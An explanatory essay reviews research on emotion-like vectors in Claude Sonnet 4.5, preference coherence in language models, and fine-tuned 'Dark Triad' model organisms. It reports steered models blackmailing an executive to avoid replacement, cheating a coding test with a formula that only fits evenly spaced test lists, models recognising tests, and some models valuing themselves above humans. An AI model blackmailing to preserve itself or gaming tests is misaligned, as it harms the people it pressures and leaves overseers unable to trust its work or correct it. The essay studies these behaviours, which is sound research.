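Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as guilt, calm or desperation, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

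The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In two messages that differed only in the dose, a user wrote that he had taken a painkiller and felt great. Activity along the "terrified" vector was higher when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

To test whether the vectors affected the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between every pair of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector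 and 15% with the "hostile" one.

The vectors also changed the model's behavior in more serious tests. In one, the model plays an office assistant that learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity and recorded how often the model used blackmail in the first test and cheated in the second.

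| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Cheating on the adding task took some skill. The model had to notice that the test lists were evenly spaced, so that a formula would give the total without adding every number:

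total = (number of entries / 2) × (first entry + last entry)

For the numbers from 1 to 100, this gives 50 × 101 = 5,050. In one run with extra desperation, the program checked ten entries for even spacing and then applied the formula, so it would have given a wrong total for a list that broke the pattern later. The model programmed competently and explained itself in an ordinary tone. Its aim had changed from solving the problem to passing the test, but its wording didn't show this.

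A little anger made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model expose the affair to the entire company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Strong anger spoiled the plan, as it might in a person. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the unaltered model politely explained how this could be coincidence and suggested a test. Adding the "loving" vector made it praise his gift instead, and subtracting the vector made it more blunt. Warmth and honesty were hard to adjust separately in this system.

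These experiments changed something more like a mood than a set of values. A desperate man may steal although he still values honesty, and he may regret it when he is calm. Training the model as an assistant came closer to changing its values. Its preferences among the 64 activities stayed much the same, except that it became less willing to do harmful or unsafe things. So training can change some preferences and leave most others alone, though this training also taught the model many other things.

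The results are also limited evidence about deployed systems. The researchers ran the blackmail test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

### Representation and feeling

None of this shows that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They point out that the same method could find a vector for hunger or physical soreness, even though a language model has no stomach or muscles. A representation of hunger helps the model predict what hungry people write, and its representation of guilt could work in the same way.

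The model's emotion concepts also work differently from human emotions. A woman who has just had terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The model may instead reconstruct the emotion from the earlier text whenever it is needed. It also used the same vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters.

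That last finding bears on the comparison with psychopathy, because a fear vector that applies equally to any character looks more like an understanding of fear than concern for anyone's safety. But adding to the vectors also changes what the model does. Such a system would be a poor match for a person with psychopathy who knows emotions only through words, because its knowledge of emotion words strongly influences its choices.

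Defenders of the comparison could answer that the model becomes more likely to blackmail when desperate because it imitates stories in which desperate people do so. This is probably right, though it doesn't make the blackmail less harmful to the victim. If so, the model learned about emotion from people with complete brains, and its emotions are weak evidence about whether a copied cortex would have any.

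### Preferences that become more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have highly coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. It asked models to choose between outcomes many times and tested whether the answers fitted a single scale of value, known as a utility function. If values were only a role that a model plays, we might expect its preferences to be inconsistent.

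Coherence here includes consistency across choices. If a model prefers saving a forest to saving a museum, and the museum to a bridge, it should prefer the forest to the bridge. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45 possible sets of answers, of which only 10! put the outcomes in a consistent order:

10! / 2^45 ≈ 1 in 10 million

A model that answered at random would almost never be consistent, but a model's consistency might come from its training text, because writers broadly agree that some outcomes are worse than others.

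The larger models were generally more capable, so ability is connected here to how consistent a model's preferences are, but not to how decent they are. Some models valued themselves above humans, and some had preferences opposed to the interests of particular people. Preferences can be consistent even if they rank cruelty first. The finding therefore fits the orthogonality thesis, but it counts against the idea that a capable model has no preferences worth studying.

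The results come from models available by early 2025 and concern stated choices. A model's answers about which outcomes it would give up for others may not match what it does during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues also proposed ways to control these preferences, which assumes that developers can change them without rebuilding the model.

### Dark traits in people and models

Psychologists use the term "Dark Triad" for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would take on these traits and behave like people who have them.

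The researchers first gave 318 people questionnaires about dark traits and empathy, along with moral dilemmas and games about risk and lying. They then fine-tuned seven models on questionnaire items with the most extreme answers, using only 36 items for Machiavellianism. They made versions for each trait, for all three together and for the opposites, which gave them 56 models to test. All seven original models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 or 2025, so newer systems might respond differently.

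The models then answered a different questionnaire that contained none of the training items. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average psychopathy score rose from 2.16 in the original models to 3.58 in those trained to be psychopathic. The trained models' self-reported concern for other people's suffering was also much lower, while their self-reported cognitive empathy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is the pattern we would expect from the comparison between machines and psychopaths.

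The training was less specific than those figures suggest. The models trained to be Machiavellian scored 3.86 for psychopathy, higher than the models trained for psychopathy. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained for. The models may have learned something like "answer as a bad person would" instead of three distinct personalities.

The moral dilemmas give a better idea of whether the models still understood what they read. In some, a harmful act would bring enough benefit that someone judging by consequences might accept it. In others, the benefit was too small to justify the harm on any common view. The original models accepted harm in 49.6% of the first kind and 22.3% of the second, a gap of 27.3 points. The psychopathic models accepted it in 70.6% and 50.2%, a gap of 20.4 points. They were much more willing to cause harm and somewhat worse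 at distinguishing the two kinds of dilemma, but they still distinguished them.

A model that answered at random would accept harm in half of the dilemmas, so a figure of 50.2% is hard to interpret by itself. The test of lying has the same problem. The psychopathic models lied for gain in an average of 1.53 of three trials, compared with 1.03 for the original models, but random answers would give 1.5. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their models had become generally less useful and worse at following instructions because they had adapted too closely to short answers. They did not measure how much ability the models had lost. The experiment therefore cannot show that callousness increased while intelligence stayed the same.

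The claim that the models mirrored human behaviour is also too strong for psychopathy. Among the people in the study, low affective empathy, being male and being younger predicted psychopathy scores. After accounting for these, willingness to harm and lying did not improve the prediction. The psychopathic models lied more and accepted more harm, which fits the popular idea of a psychopath better than it fits these participants. A model trained on human writing would have learned that popular idea from its training data.

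### Whether human questionnaires measure anything in a model

When a person agrees on a questionnaire that he enjoys seeing others suffer, psychologists treat the answer as a sign of a trait that also affects his behavior. They can check it against his history or what his friends say. A language model may agree because agreement is the likely next line for the character it is playing. If starting the conversation differently changed the character, the model's score would reflect the conversation more than the model itself.

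Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence, that vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak tests of causes lead researchers who describe models in human terms to read too much into what models do. According to Domingues and colleagues, the same group found that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A result that depends that much on the judge may be no more stable than the questionnaire it was meant to improve on.

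The effects that Lulla and colleagues found carried over from one questionnaire to another, and from questionnaires to dilemmas, which shows that the training changed more than a few memorised answers. But both kinds of test asked for a number or a choice between two options, so a habit of picking the nastier option could explain the agreement between them. Lulla and colleagues left out games in which a player must respond to events over many turns, partly because these do not fit a test with a single question and answer. Such games would have shown whether a callous model could also pursue a plan.

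Models may also seem to turn bad more easily than good because the questionnaire has a maximum score. Lulla told Crable that strongly prosocial prompts made models merely "kind of neutral". But the original models in her study already averaged about 4.5 out of 5 on the two measures of affective empathy, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise, and the questionnaire could not show whether a model already near the maximum had become kinder.
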